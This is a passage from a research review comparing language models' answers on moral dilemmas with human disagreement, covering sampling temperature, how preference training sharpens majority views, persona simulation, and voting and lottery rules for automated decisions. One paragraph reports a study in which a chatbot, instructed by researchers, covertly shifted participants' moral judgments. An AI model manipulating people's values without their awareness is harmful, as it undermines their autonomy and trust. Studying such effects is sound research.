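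This happened often in questions about duties and excuses. The reason people gave most often was that the excuse was irrelevant (37.9%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. When people judged such an excuse on a moral principle, they most often cited keeping promises, which the models rarely mentioned.

For everyday wrongdoing, people and models could choose several principles from a list of ten as their reasons. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists as the number of principles on both, divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 0.35 between a person and a model, 0.42 between two people, and 0.69 between two of the leading models. A model's reasons therefore differed from a person's only slightly more than two people's reasons differed from each other. Because the three leading models resembled one another far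 more than people did, consulting several of them would recover less of the variety in human reasons than consulting several people. However, the human data came from only five annotators with similar Central European backgrounds.

Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, tested ChatGPT 4.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 12 dilemmas that earlier studies had put to 1,675 Iranians who spoke Persian and English. The dilemmas ranged from pushing a stranger in front of a trolley to keeping the money in a lost wallet or lying on a résumé. The models were no longer new when the study came out in January 2026. Both sometimes chose the option that saved the most lives and sometimes followed a moral rule against it, depending on the scenario.

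This counts against the idea that models apply one moral theory everywhere, but it is weak evidence of how strongly they hold each choice. Some dilemmas required a yes or no and others a rating of each option from 1 to 7, so the answers do not combine into a single measure of preference strength. The dilemmas had also appeared in earlier research, and some may have been in the models' training data. The human answers are not a fixed standard either, because they came from people responding in a first or a second language. Research finds that people more often accept sacrificing one person to save several when they use a foreign language.

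## Why models' choices are more uniform than people's

A model's answers to a dilemma could be less divided than people's for several reasons, and more than one can apply in the same study. The comparison is between one respondent and thousands. The temperature setting may exaggerate the model's preferences, and post-training may have exaggerated them already. The model may also answer a contested question as if it had a correct answer, or the format may provide no way to express doubt.

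### One respondent against many

A model is more like one respondent than like a crowd, and one person's repeated answers to the same question vary much less than different people's answers do. On the kidney pair where Boerstler and colleagues found a 63% to 37% split, two answers would match about 53% of the time if they came from different participants, compared with nearly 80% if they came from the same participant. The second figure is an estimate based on the average and spread of participants' consistency scores.

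Larger studies also find that people mostly give the same answer when asked again. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed 404 people who chose between kidney patients in at least three sessions, with six pairs repeated twice per session. On average, participants changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Some seemed to rely on fewer of the patients' features over time, while others varied without a clear pattern. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people about six dilemmas about sacrificing some lives to save others, then asked again about a week later. On average, 14% switched sides of the scale. We would expect this if each person gave their less usual answer about 8% of the time.

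Some of this consistency may come from people remembering their earlier answers. Even so, much of the gap between models and crowds is unsurprising.

A model resembles a single respondent even though its training text came from millions of people. If 80% of the passages about some dilemma favour sparing the humans, an accurate predictor of text should give that continuation a probability of about 80%. Something between the training text and the model's answer must remove this variety.

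### Asking a model to play different people

Telling a model to answer as many different people does not always make its choices less uniform. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) asked text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 from 2022, whether it is permissible to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people. Each prompt described a respondent with random traits, such as a black 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree. All 982 answers called the push impermissible, compared with 83% of people's answers.

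Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o (2024) 100 questions from American opinion surveys and had it answer each as 100 different respondents. They also repeated some questions 50 times for the same respondent, and 57% of these question-respondent pairs produced the same answer every time. Such consistency would be fine if the invented respondents differed from one another as real ones do, but their combined answers were at a total variation distance of 0.46 from the survey results. The distance was only 0.22 when the model was asked to state the percentages without role-play. It therefore described the distribution of answers more accurately than it reproduced it, as in Meister and colleagues' coin-flip experiment.

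Shuffling the options and rewording the question for each respondent cut the distance by 21%. The reduction may come more from the order effects described earlier than from a wider range of views.

Longer descriptions of the simulated person make models' answers somewhat more varied. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, described many real World Values Survey respondents in about 60 words each, covering their age, religion, trust and values. The models then gave one answer per respondent at temperature zero. The standard deviation of their answers, as a percentage of the human figure, was 58% for GPT-4o, 60% for Claude Opus 4 (2025), 65% for GPT-5.4 mini (2026) and 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025).

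Two people who fit the same description can disagree, so a model that gives each description its single most likely answer will lose that disagreement, however accurate its guesses are. More varied answers don't necessarily mean better role-play. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the respondent's actual answer 43% of the time, whereas always giving each question's most common answer would have been right 52.6% of the time.

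Asking models to answer as members of particular demographic groups did not help much on the forum dilemmas either. It can make their answers more varied, but there is little evidence that this variation matches the variation among real members of those groups.

### Temperature

A temperature below 1 makes the more likely answer even more likely. An 80 to 20 split becomes 94 to 6 at a temperature of 0.5 and 99.6 to 0.4 at 0.25. In a study run at temperature zero, such as the one in 107 languages, a model's probabilities could match the human split exactly and the model would still give one fixed answer per dilemma.

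A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so it should not make the answers more uniform. Yet the first kidney study and Park and colleagues' tests both used that setting and found near-unanimous answers.

Jang and colleagues found the same thing without any moral content. They told GPT-4o to answer "A" 70% of the time and "B" 30% of the time, and at a temperature of 1 it answered "A" in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, the answers moved to "B". The model favored the answer it was told to favor, but not in the requested proportion, which is very close to the pattern in the dilemma studies.

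Raising the temperature doesn't fix this because the models' probabilities can be too uneven. On some of these tasks, the most likely answer was about a million times as probable as the next. Turning that into a 70 to 30 split would take a temperature of about 17. OpenAI allows at most 2, and in the kidney study GPT-4o already produced gibberish at that setting. Similarly, in Ziaei's test of an open model fine-tuned on survey answers, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of the model's answers.

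### How post-training can sharpen a preference

The uniformity must therefore already be in the model's probabilities, and post-training is the most likely source. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of replies. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores each reply, fitting it so that the difference between two replies' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. They then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its original probabilities.

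If this last step works perfectly, the result for two possible answers is

log-odds after training = original log-odds + (score difference) / β.

Suppose the original model would spare the humans over the pets 80% of the time, and 80% of raters prefer that answer. The odds are 4 to 1 in both cases, so both log-odds are ln 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.5, training divides the raters' log-odds by 0.5 to get 2.77 and adds this to the model's 1.39. The new log-odds are 4.16, which correspond to odds of 64 to 1, so the trained model spares the humans 98.5% of the time.

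The table shows how often the trained model would spare the humans for other values, always starting from 80%.

| Raters who prefer sparing the humans | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 94% | 98.5% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 86% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 73% | 64% | 6.5% |

Even at β = 1, an 80 to 20 split becomes 94 to 6, because the majority counts twice, once in the original model and once in the raters' choices. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically use much smaller values, between 0.01 and 0.1. In the last row, where β = 0.1, a modest majority of raters on the other side is enough to reverse the model's preference and make it nearly uniform in the new direction. The same mechanism could therefore both exaggerate majority preferences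 and produce firm preferences that most people reject.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". They show that it can occur even if the reward model captures the raters' split perfectly, so better data on disagreement would not be enough to prevent it.

The calculation assumes that raters compared two bare verdicts on the dilemma in question. In practice, they mostly compare whole replies to ordinary requests, and may care more about a reply's tone or caution than about its verdict. The calculation also assumes that training runs to its end point, but developers can stop well before then. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in one widely used dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise. Sharpening helps remove such errors, as a majority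 vote would, but it also suppresses minority moral views in the same way.

Changing the penalty changes the result, which is good evidence that the mechanism is real. When Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a term that rewards varied answers, the trained models' preferences moved closer to the reward model's. Their measure of the mismatch fell by 29% for Llama 2 7B (2023) and by 41% for an older, smaller model. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the model near its original probabilities. In theory, a large enough weight on variety reproduces the raters' split exactly. In their experiments, the replies got worse before the weight was that large, so they compromised between variety and quality.

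### Before and after post-training

Researchers can also compare a base model with the assistant made from it. Jang and colleagues asked three such pairs of small models, from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, to draw answers from stated distributions, such as the flip of a fair coin. The average distance between the models' answers and the requested distribution was 0.19 to 0.20 for the base models, and 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 for the assistants.

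A control version of the Qwen base model, given much more training on text and code but none as an assistant, did no worse than the original (0.17). As the changes from assistant training were gradually added to the Qwen base model, the average probability of its most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95. Assistant training seems to be the only plausible cause of this rise.

The type of training responsible is less clear. The table shows results for two models at successive stages: training on example conversations, training on preferences between replies, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The first row is Ziaei's ratio of the model's standard deviation to people's, where lower means more uniform. The second is Jang and colleagues' measure of distance from the requested distribution, where higher means worse.

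| | Base | Example conversations | Preferences | Checkable tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B to Tulu 3 (2024) | 1.22 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| OLMo 2 (2024) | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

In the first row, example conversations remove half of the spread and preference training restores a little. This is not evidence against the formula above, which concerns only preference training, because Ziaei ran these models at temperature zero, where only the most likely answer counts. Sharpening an 80% probability to 99% doesn't change that answer, so the test could not have detected the effect. The second row comes from repeated sampling, which can detect it, and there preference training reduced the spread about as much as the example conversations did.

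Preference training can't be the only cause, though. The Mistral assistant's developers say they trained it on example conversations, without human feedback on pairs of replies, and it still did far worse than its base model. This may be because example conversations show a single reply to each request, usually in one consistent voice, so the model learns to write as one assistant instead of many authors.

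The effect extends beyond opinions to factual questions. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 such questions from both the base and assistant versions of Qwen3-14B. All ten answers were similar on 1% of the questions for the base model and on 28.5% for the assistant.

However, not all of the variation in base models' answers reflects differences among people. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), assistants' repeated answers to short scenarios varied less than people's, while base models gave many invalid replies and their valid ones were unstable. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models predict people's answers better than assistants do on questions that divide people, but worse on questions where people agree. Random answers would also show the base models' pattern, because they match people's answers most closely when people are evenly divided.

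Ziaei's results suggest that the base model did more than guess. It gave the respondent's actual answer 50.3% of the time, almost as often as the version trained on example conversations (51.2%), and its overall distribution of answers was the closest to people's of all the models tested. But its spread was still 22% too wide, so skipping post-training would make answers somewhat too random instead of too uniform.

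### Answering a matter of opinion as if it were a fact

GPT-3.5's answers were also uniform, or nearly so, on questions other than the one about the man on the trolley tracks. Park and colleagues ran 14 psychology studies on the model, with about 1,000 runs each at a temperature of 1. In six of the studies, at least 99% of runs gave the same answer to a central question, which left too little variation for the planned analysis. They called this the "correct answer" effect because the model answered questions of opinion as if they had a correct answer.

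The table compares some of its answers with those of the thousands of participants in Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology studies. The chairman in the second and third rows approves a business plan with a side effect.

| Share of answers | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, options reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing the man is impermissible | 83% | 100% | over 99% |
| The chairman deserves the most blame possible for a harmful side effect | 49% | 100% | 94% |
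| The chairman deserves the most praise possible for a helpful side effect | 1% | over 99% | 4% |
| Would go to a distant store for a discount on the dearer of two items | 32% | 100% | over 99% |
| Conservative, when asked about own politics | 23% | over 99% | 0% |

The model's choices were uniform even when they did not follow a human majority. In the first two rows, the model exaggerated a majority preference. In the third and fourth, it was just as uniform on an answer that few people or a minority gave. In the last row, it nearly always chose whichever end of the political scale came last.

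The model's answers were also not uniform on every question. When the question was about diverting the trolley instead of pushing the man, 36% of runs called the action permissible. A fixed setting such as temperature can't explain why the answers varied on one trolley question but not the other.

"Correct answer" describes the pattern well, but Park and colleagues did not test whether models choose uniformly because they treat one answer as correct. Jang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, since a model can evidently settle on one answer without treating it as correct. A request for a random number has no correct answer, yet GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls when asked for one from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of calls when asked for one from 1 to 10. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls.

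Results for newer models are more mixed. Among the 2025 models that compared moral principles, only GPT-5.2 was often near-certain, and most models in the August 2026 kidney study left the decision to chance. If these models have a "correct answer" effect, that answer may now be neutrality.

### Agents trained on explicit preferences

Developers could instead train a model on a stated moral theory. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026, first released in 2025), Lu, Dhanda and colleagues trained two GPT-4o agents, each on 400 worked examples of a two-player game in which both players gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. The "rational" agent's examples showed choices that maximised its own payoff, while the "moral" agent's showed choices that gave equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would get if the other player made the same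 choice.

Lu and colleagues then tested the agents on what they call the Moral Machine dilemma. The questions and human answers come from surveys published in 2016, before the large online experiment, so they give no AMCEs. In one scenario, a self-driving car can swerve and kill its passenger or stay on course and kill ten pedestrians. Of 182 people, 21% said that staying was the moral choice when they imagined themselves as the passenger, and 26% when they imagined someone else. The rational agent, the moral agent and the original GPT-4o never chose staying in 200 runs each.

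Most people also favoured swerving, so the models' unanimity exaggerates a majority preference. Fine-tuning did not cause this exaggeration, because GPT-4o was already unanimous, but it did not reduce it either. Each training example had one optimal answer, calculated from a formula, so the data did not represent disagreement. Combining the two agents would not help on this question, because their different principles led to the same verdict.

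The moral and rational agents did differ on what they would buy. Lu and colleagues asked how likely each agent was to buy a car that saves the most lives, even if it might sacrifice a family member. The moral agent's average was 66 out of 100 and the rational agent's was 20. The rational agent's standard deviation was 40, which is possible with an average of 20 on this scale only if 80% of the answers were 0 and 20% were 100. Its answers were therefore split in the same proportions as people's are over humans and pets, but none were moderate.

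### Forced choices and compromises

A forced choice records a slight preference the same way as a strong one. People whose slight preferences differ will split, while a model with the same slight preference in every run can look unanimous. The format can also make people look more divided than they are, as the coin-flip version of the kidney experiment showed.

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (June 2026), Choi, Yang and colleagues tested what happens when dilemmas offer better options than a coin flip. They took 307 two-option dilemmas, about half based on film plots and half on decisions that an AI system might face, and added two options to each. One was a compromise that kept an important aim from each side. The other reframed the conflict, for example by bringing in someone whose interests the original options ignored.

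People chose one of the added options about 61% of the time. The 15 models, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (all 2025), did so 60% of the time on average. The closeness of these figures is a coincidence produced by averaging.

| Share choosing an added option | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Options written by people (164 dilemmas) | 60% | 41% |
| Options written by GPT-5 (143 dilemmas) | 62% | 82% |

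Models from every developer preferred the GPT-5 options, so the preference isn't just a bias in GPT-5 towards its own style. The two sets used different dilemmas, which could explain part of the difference, although people's choices barely changed between them.

The prompt also affected the models' choices. It included instructions to consider whether an option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict, and the last criterion favours a compromise. When Choi and colleagues gave 12 of the models a neutral prompt, the average share choosing an added option fell from 58% to 49%.

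These results show that a two-option format hides a preference for compromise in both people and models. They can't show whether extra options make a model's answers more varied, because most of the models ran at temperature zero and the researchers kept only the majority answer from five wordings of each dilemma. Models and people had only a weak tendency to compromise on the same dilemmas. Where people's most common choice was one of the two original options, the models also chose an original option about 50% of the time, compared with 40% across all the dilemmas.

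## Whether a model should reproduce human moral disagreement

Exaggeration is a defect only if a model's answers ought to match people's in the first place. The case that they should has three premises:

1. A model's moral choices should represent people's moral views.
2. Representing those views includes representing how strongly and how widely people hold them.
3. Models that exaggerate majority preferences do not represent them in this way.

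Measurement can test the third premise, which holds for some models and attributes but not others. Whether the first two hold depends on what someone uses the model for.

"Strongly" in the second premise could also mean either that many people hold a view or that they hold it deeply. A forced choice does not record how much a person cares, so a population could split 80 to 20 even if the minority cares far more than the majority. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) similarly argue in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that if people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, that does not mean saving the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. A model that reproduced the human split exactly would represent only how many people hold each view.

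Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three ways a model could handle disagreement, using the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. The model could describe the main positions, such as expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, or keeping current access. It could follow a stated priority, such as access for people with limited mobility. Or it could give each answer as often as the public does, say 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Only the third approach requires the model to match the human split.

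### Simulating survey respondents

Both premises hold almost by definition when a researcher uses a model to stand in for the public. Suppose the researcher wants a survey to include at least 100 people who hold the minority view. If 20% of the public holds it, 500 respondents should be enough. If the model's estimate is 5%, the researcher would recruit 2,000. If the model never gives the minority answer, the researcher might leave that answer off the questionnaire.

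Sorensen and colleagues warn that a model matched to a population will often voice a common opinion even if the opinion is harmful. In a simulated survey, however, leaving that opinion out would falsify the result. They also ask which population a general chatbot such as ChatGPT should match. A survey researcher can specify the population, but for a general chatbot there is no obvious choice.

To reproduce human moral disagreement, a model has to draw its varied answers from views that people hold. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) gives the example of a model that had to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision. The model began by remarking that it might not be able to see the details of the US-Mexican border. Models tend to describe a split in opinion better than they reproduce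 it, so a researcher may do better to ask what percentage of people hold each view.

### Advising one person

Suppose 80% of people think that someone should report a colleague's misconduct, and many users ask a chatbot about a case like this. A model that matches the human split will tell 80% of users to report it and 20% not to. Each user gets one verdict, chosen by chance rather than by the details of their situation, and cannot tell that others got the opposite one.

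When a model gives advice, Sorensen and colleagues instead recommend that it present all reasonable answers. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A model that gave the same reply every time could still represent disagreement if that reply explained both sides. Forced-choice tests cannot detect this because they record only which option the model picked.

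Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable. If the range is too wide, the model creates a false balance by giving a fringe view the same space as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, although they note that the models of the time were poor at this. There is also little research on this kind of advice. Wu and Bodhwani sorted the studies in their review by what the model had to do and whose views it had to represent. Of the 38 resulting entries, four were about covering the range of views, 16 about following a given perspective and 18 about matching a distribution.

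An adviser can also work from the user's own values. Someone who says that loyalty matters most to them may want to know what follows from that, and the views of the other 80% are irrelevant to that question.

### Whether one widely used adviser narrows moral views

Advice that is good for one person could still have a bad effect when millions of people get it. Sourati and colleagues argue that people who rely on the same few models will come to write, think and judge more alike.

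A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose people split 80 to 20, everyone consults the same model, and 10% of those who get advice against their own view change their minds. If the model always recommends the majority's answer, the minority shrinks from 20% to 18%. After ten rounds at the same rate, it falls to 7%.

Now suppose that the model recommends the minority's answer 20% of the time. In each round, 16% of all people hold the minority view and hear the majority's, and another 16% hold the majority view and hear the minority's. Equal numbers switch in each direction, so the split stays at 80 to 20. This is the best argument for the second premise as it applies to advice, though the model preserves the split by giving some people arbitrary recommendations.

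A model that explained both sides of a dilemma would avoid making arbitrary recommendations, but adding the percentage of people on each side could make those in the minority waver. Seeing a forum's verdicts had that effect in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

There is good evidence that a model can change a person's moral judgment. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants read advice from ChatGPT about sacrificing one life to save five, then said what they thought was right. The advice influenced their answers even when it came without an argument. Sourati and colleagues also cite experiments in which people wrote about social media with help from a model set up to favour or oppose it. The participants' writing tended to follow the model's stance, and their opinions shifted in a later survey.

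*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed people for longer. Its 53 participants rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four with a control chatbot. The persuasive chatbot moved judgments by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and the effect grew to 1.0 to 2.1 two weeks later. Participants did not realise that it was trying to persuade them. The control chatbot had no effect, so discussing a moral question with a chatbot does not automatically change a person's mind.

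None of these experiments measured whether a population's views became more alike. The chatbot in the 2026 study could make people either stricter or more lenient, so it could have widened disagreement as easily as narrowed it. Different models can recommend opposite choices, as they did with the kidney patients, and a model with an unpopular preference would pull its users away from the majority. A direct test would compare the spread of moral views among users and non-users over several years. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that long-term studies are lacking and that diversity has drawbacks when people need to coordinate.

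### Making a decision by vote or by lottery

A self-driving car cannot explain both sides of a dilemma and leave the choice to someone else. A fleet may also need one consistent rule, so that passengers, pedestrians and regulators know what the cars will do. Wu and Bodhwani want models to represent disagreement, but they accept that combining people's preferences into one can be useful when a system has to act. Sorensen and colleagues say that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control.

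If 80% of people favour a rule, a majority vote selects that rule every time. A model that matches the split would instead choose between the two views at random, following the minority 20% of the time. In 1,000 crashes where a car must kill either humans or pets, a car that matched the split among the Moral Machine's users would kill the humans in about 200.

Noothigattu and colleagues built a system of the first kind from 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million Moral Machine users. It estimates how much weight each user gives to features such as age and number, and combines these estimates into one set of weights. In a new dilemma, it picks the option with the higher score. They prove that, under their assumptions, many common voting rules would accept the same option. The system is only for cases where every technical and legal way out has failed. They use votes because philosophers have not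 agreed on the correct principles, and they cite the argument that combining many people's views can cancel out individual mistakes. The system gives the same answer every time it faces a given dilemma, so its answers are as uniform as those of the models that researchers criticise.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, object that averaging weights gives a minority less than its share of the decisions. They imagine two groups, each with a single set of weights, and count how often the decision matches the minority's preference when the groups disagree. The table applies their formula to a minority of 20%.

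| Dilemmas on which the groups disagree | Disagreements the minority wins |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 6 | 19.6% |
| 3 in 6 | 15.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 6.0% |

The minority loses most when its views are furthest from the majority's. These figures also assume that people report their preferences honestly. If people misstate them to gain influence, the majority wins every disagreement in any stable outcome, where neither group can gain by changing its report. Using the median weight for each feature removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every disagreement even if everyone is honest.

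In a lottery called "random dictatorship", the system picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. A 20% minority then wins 20% of disagreements, and nobody gains by lying about their preferences. A model that matched the human split on every dilemma would give each answer with the same probability as this lottery. Feffer and colleagues report that economists have criticized such methods for leaving too much to chance, and have questioned whether one person's preferences should settle a momentous social decision. Feffer and colleagues suggest that people should debate the issue as well as use a voting method.

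*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that developers would not always have to run such a lottery, because a single fixed version of a system can have the same average effect. It also warns that a random dictatorship can carry out a majority's weak preferences while doing disproportionate harm to the minority. A lottery between views, like a vote, counts people equally regardless of how much each has at stake. In the paper's analysis of four datasets, the overall loss was smaller where majorities were larger.

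Some researchers who favour randomised voting would still side with the majority every time in a two-option dilemma. They propose a "maximal lottery", a mix of options that no other mix would beat in a majority vote on average. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that this mix puts all its weight on one option if a majority prefers that option to each of the others. It becomes random when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the maximal lottery gives each option a one-in-three chance.

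*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends training language models to give the answer the majority prefers. It criticizes the usual training on human preferences because the resulting model can give a different answer. By this standard, a model that follows an 80% majority 100% of the time is behaving correctly.

### Why the kidney researchers compare one model with many people

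Dickerson and colleagues compare a model's answers with a population's because people deploy a single system and query it repeatedly. Over many cases, its answers replace judgments that many different people would have made. It can seem unfair to expect one model to be as divided as a population, since one person's answers vary much less than a crowd's, but the researchers reply that they are not treating the model as a population.

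If many doctors decide separately, some kidneys will go to the kind of patient that most doctors would not choose, but none will if all the doctors follow one model that never chooses such patients. This is a good reason to measure how much more strongly models favor the majority's choice than people do. Sorensen and colleagues cite a related finding that unfairness increases when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

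This doesn't mean the model should choose at random with probabilities that match how people split. A model that matched the average split in the kidney experiment would give the patient most people preferred an 83% chance of being chosen. It would neither apply a consistent rule nor give the two patients the equal chance they would get from a coin flip.

Dickerson and colleagues want systems to show several plausible recommendations and how often people would choose each one, and to have a meaningful way to defer, with a record that people can review. They also want developers to say whose values a system represents. They worry that a single confident answer hides reasonable disagreement, which makes the decision harder to challenge and may push users to decide when they would otherwise hesitate. They did not test this effect on users. Their recommendations do not require random answers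 either, so their argument better supports telling a decision-maker how people's choices divide than having a model vary its own answers to match.

### When the human preference may be wrong

Even a perfect record of what people prefer only describes their preferences. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that a system built on such a record risks the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring what ought to be done from facts alone. If a culture values members of an ethnic minority less, a self-driving car built on its preferences will protect them less. Designers could leave ethnicity out, but they would then be making their own ethical choice, and the system would no longer accurately reflect the culture's preferences. Jin and colleagues likewise say that the Moral Machine data do not prescribe how systems should act, although they call a model's distance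 from the data "misalignment".

Germany has rejected several of the preferences found in the Moral Machine study. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report by a government commission, sets out 20 rules for self-driving cars. The rules prohibit any distinction between potential victims based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. They also require cars to accept harm to animals if this prevents injury to people. The table gives the AMCEs of a car that followed these rules.

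| Preference for sparing | People's AMCE | AMCE under the German rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| humans over pets | 0.6 | 1 |
| larger groups | 0.6 to 0.7 | not fixed |
| the young | 0.5 | 0 |
| the fit | 0.2 | 0 |
| women | 0.1 | 0 |

The entry for larger groups is open because the commission prohibited offsetting victims against one another but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It also warned that a choice between one human life and another depends too much on the situation to be standardised. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, commission member Christoph Lütge justified the ban on distinctions by age, physical condition or sex by appealing to human dignity. The ban became law in 2021, according to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2021). The law requires a driverless car's accident-avoidance system to give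 the highest priority to human life, without weighing lives by personal characteristics such as age or sex.

By these rules, GPT-4's preference for humans over pets is better than people's because it is stronger. GPT-4o's preference for the young is weaker than people's, which brings it closer to the German target but counts as a shortfall when the human average is the standard.

Gender is the hardest case because people's preference is weak but real. Matching people means an AMCE of 0.1, or sparing the women about 55% of the time, while treating the sexes equally, as the German standard requires, means an AMCE of 0. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto found values of 0.4 for GPT-4 and 0.7 for three Claude models from 2024, which are too high by either standard. But a model that ignored gender would meet the German standard and still be as far from people's preference as a model with an AMCE of 0.2. Asking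 people what they want doesn't settle which standard to use, because nearly all of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment of men and women when they had the option.
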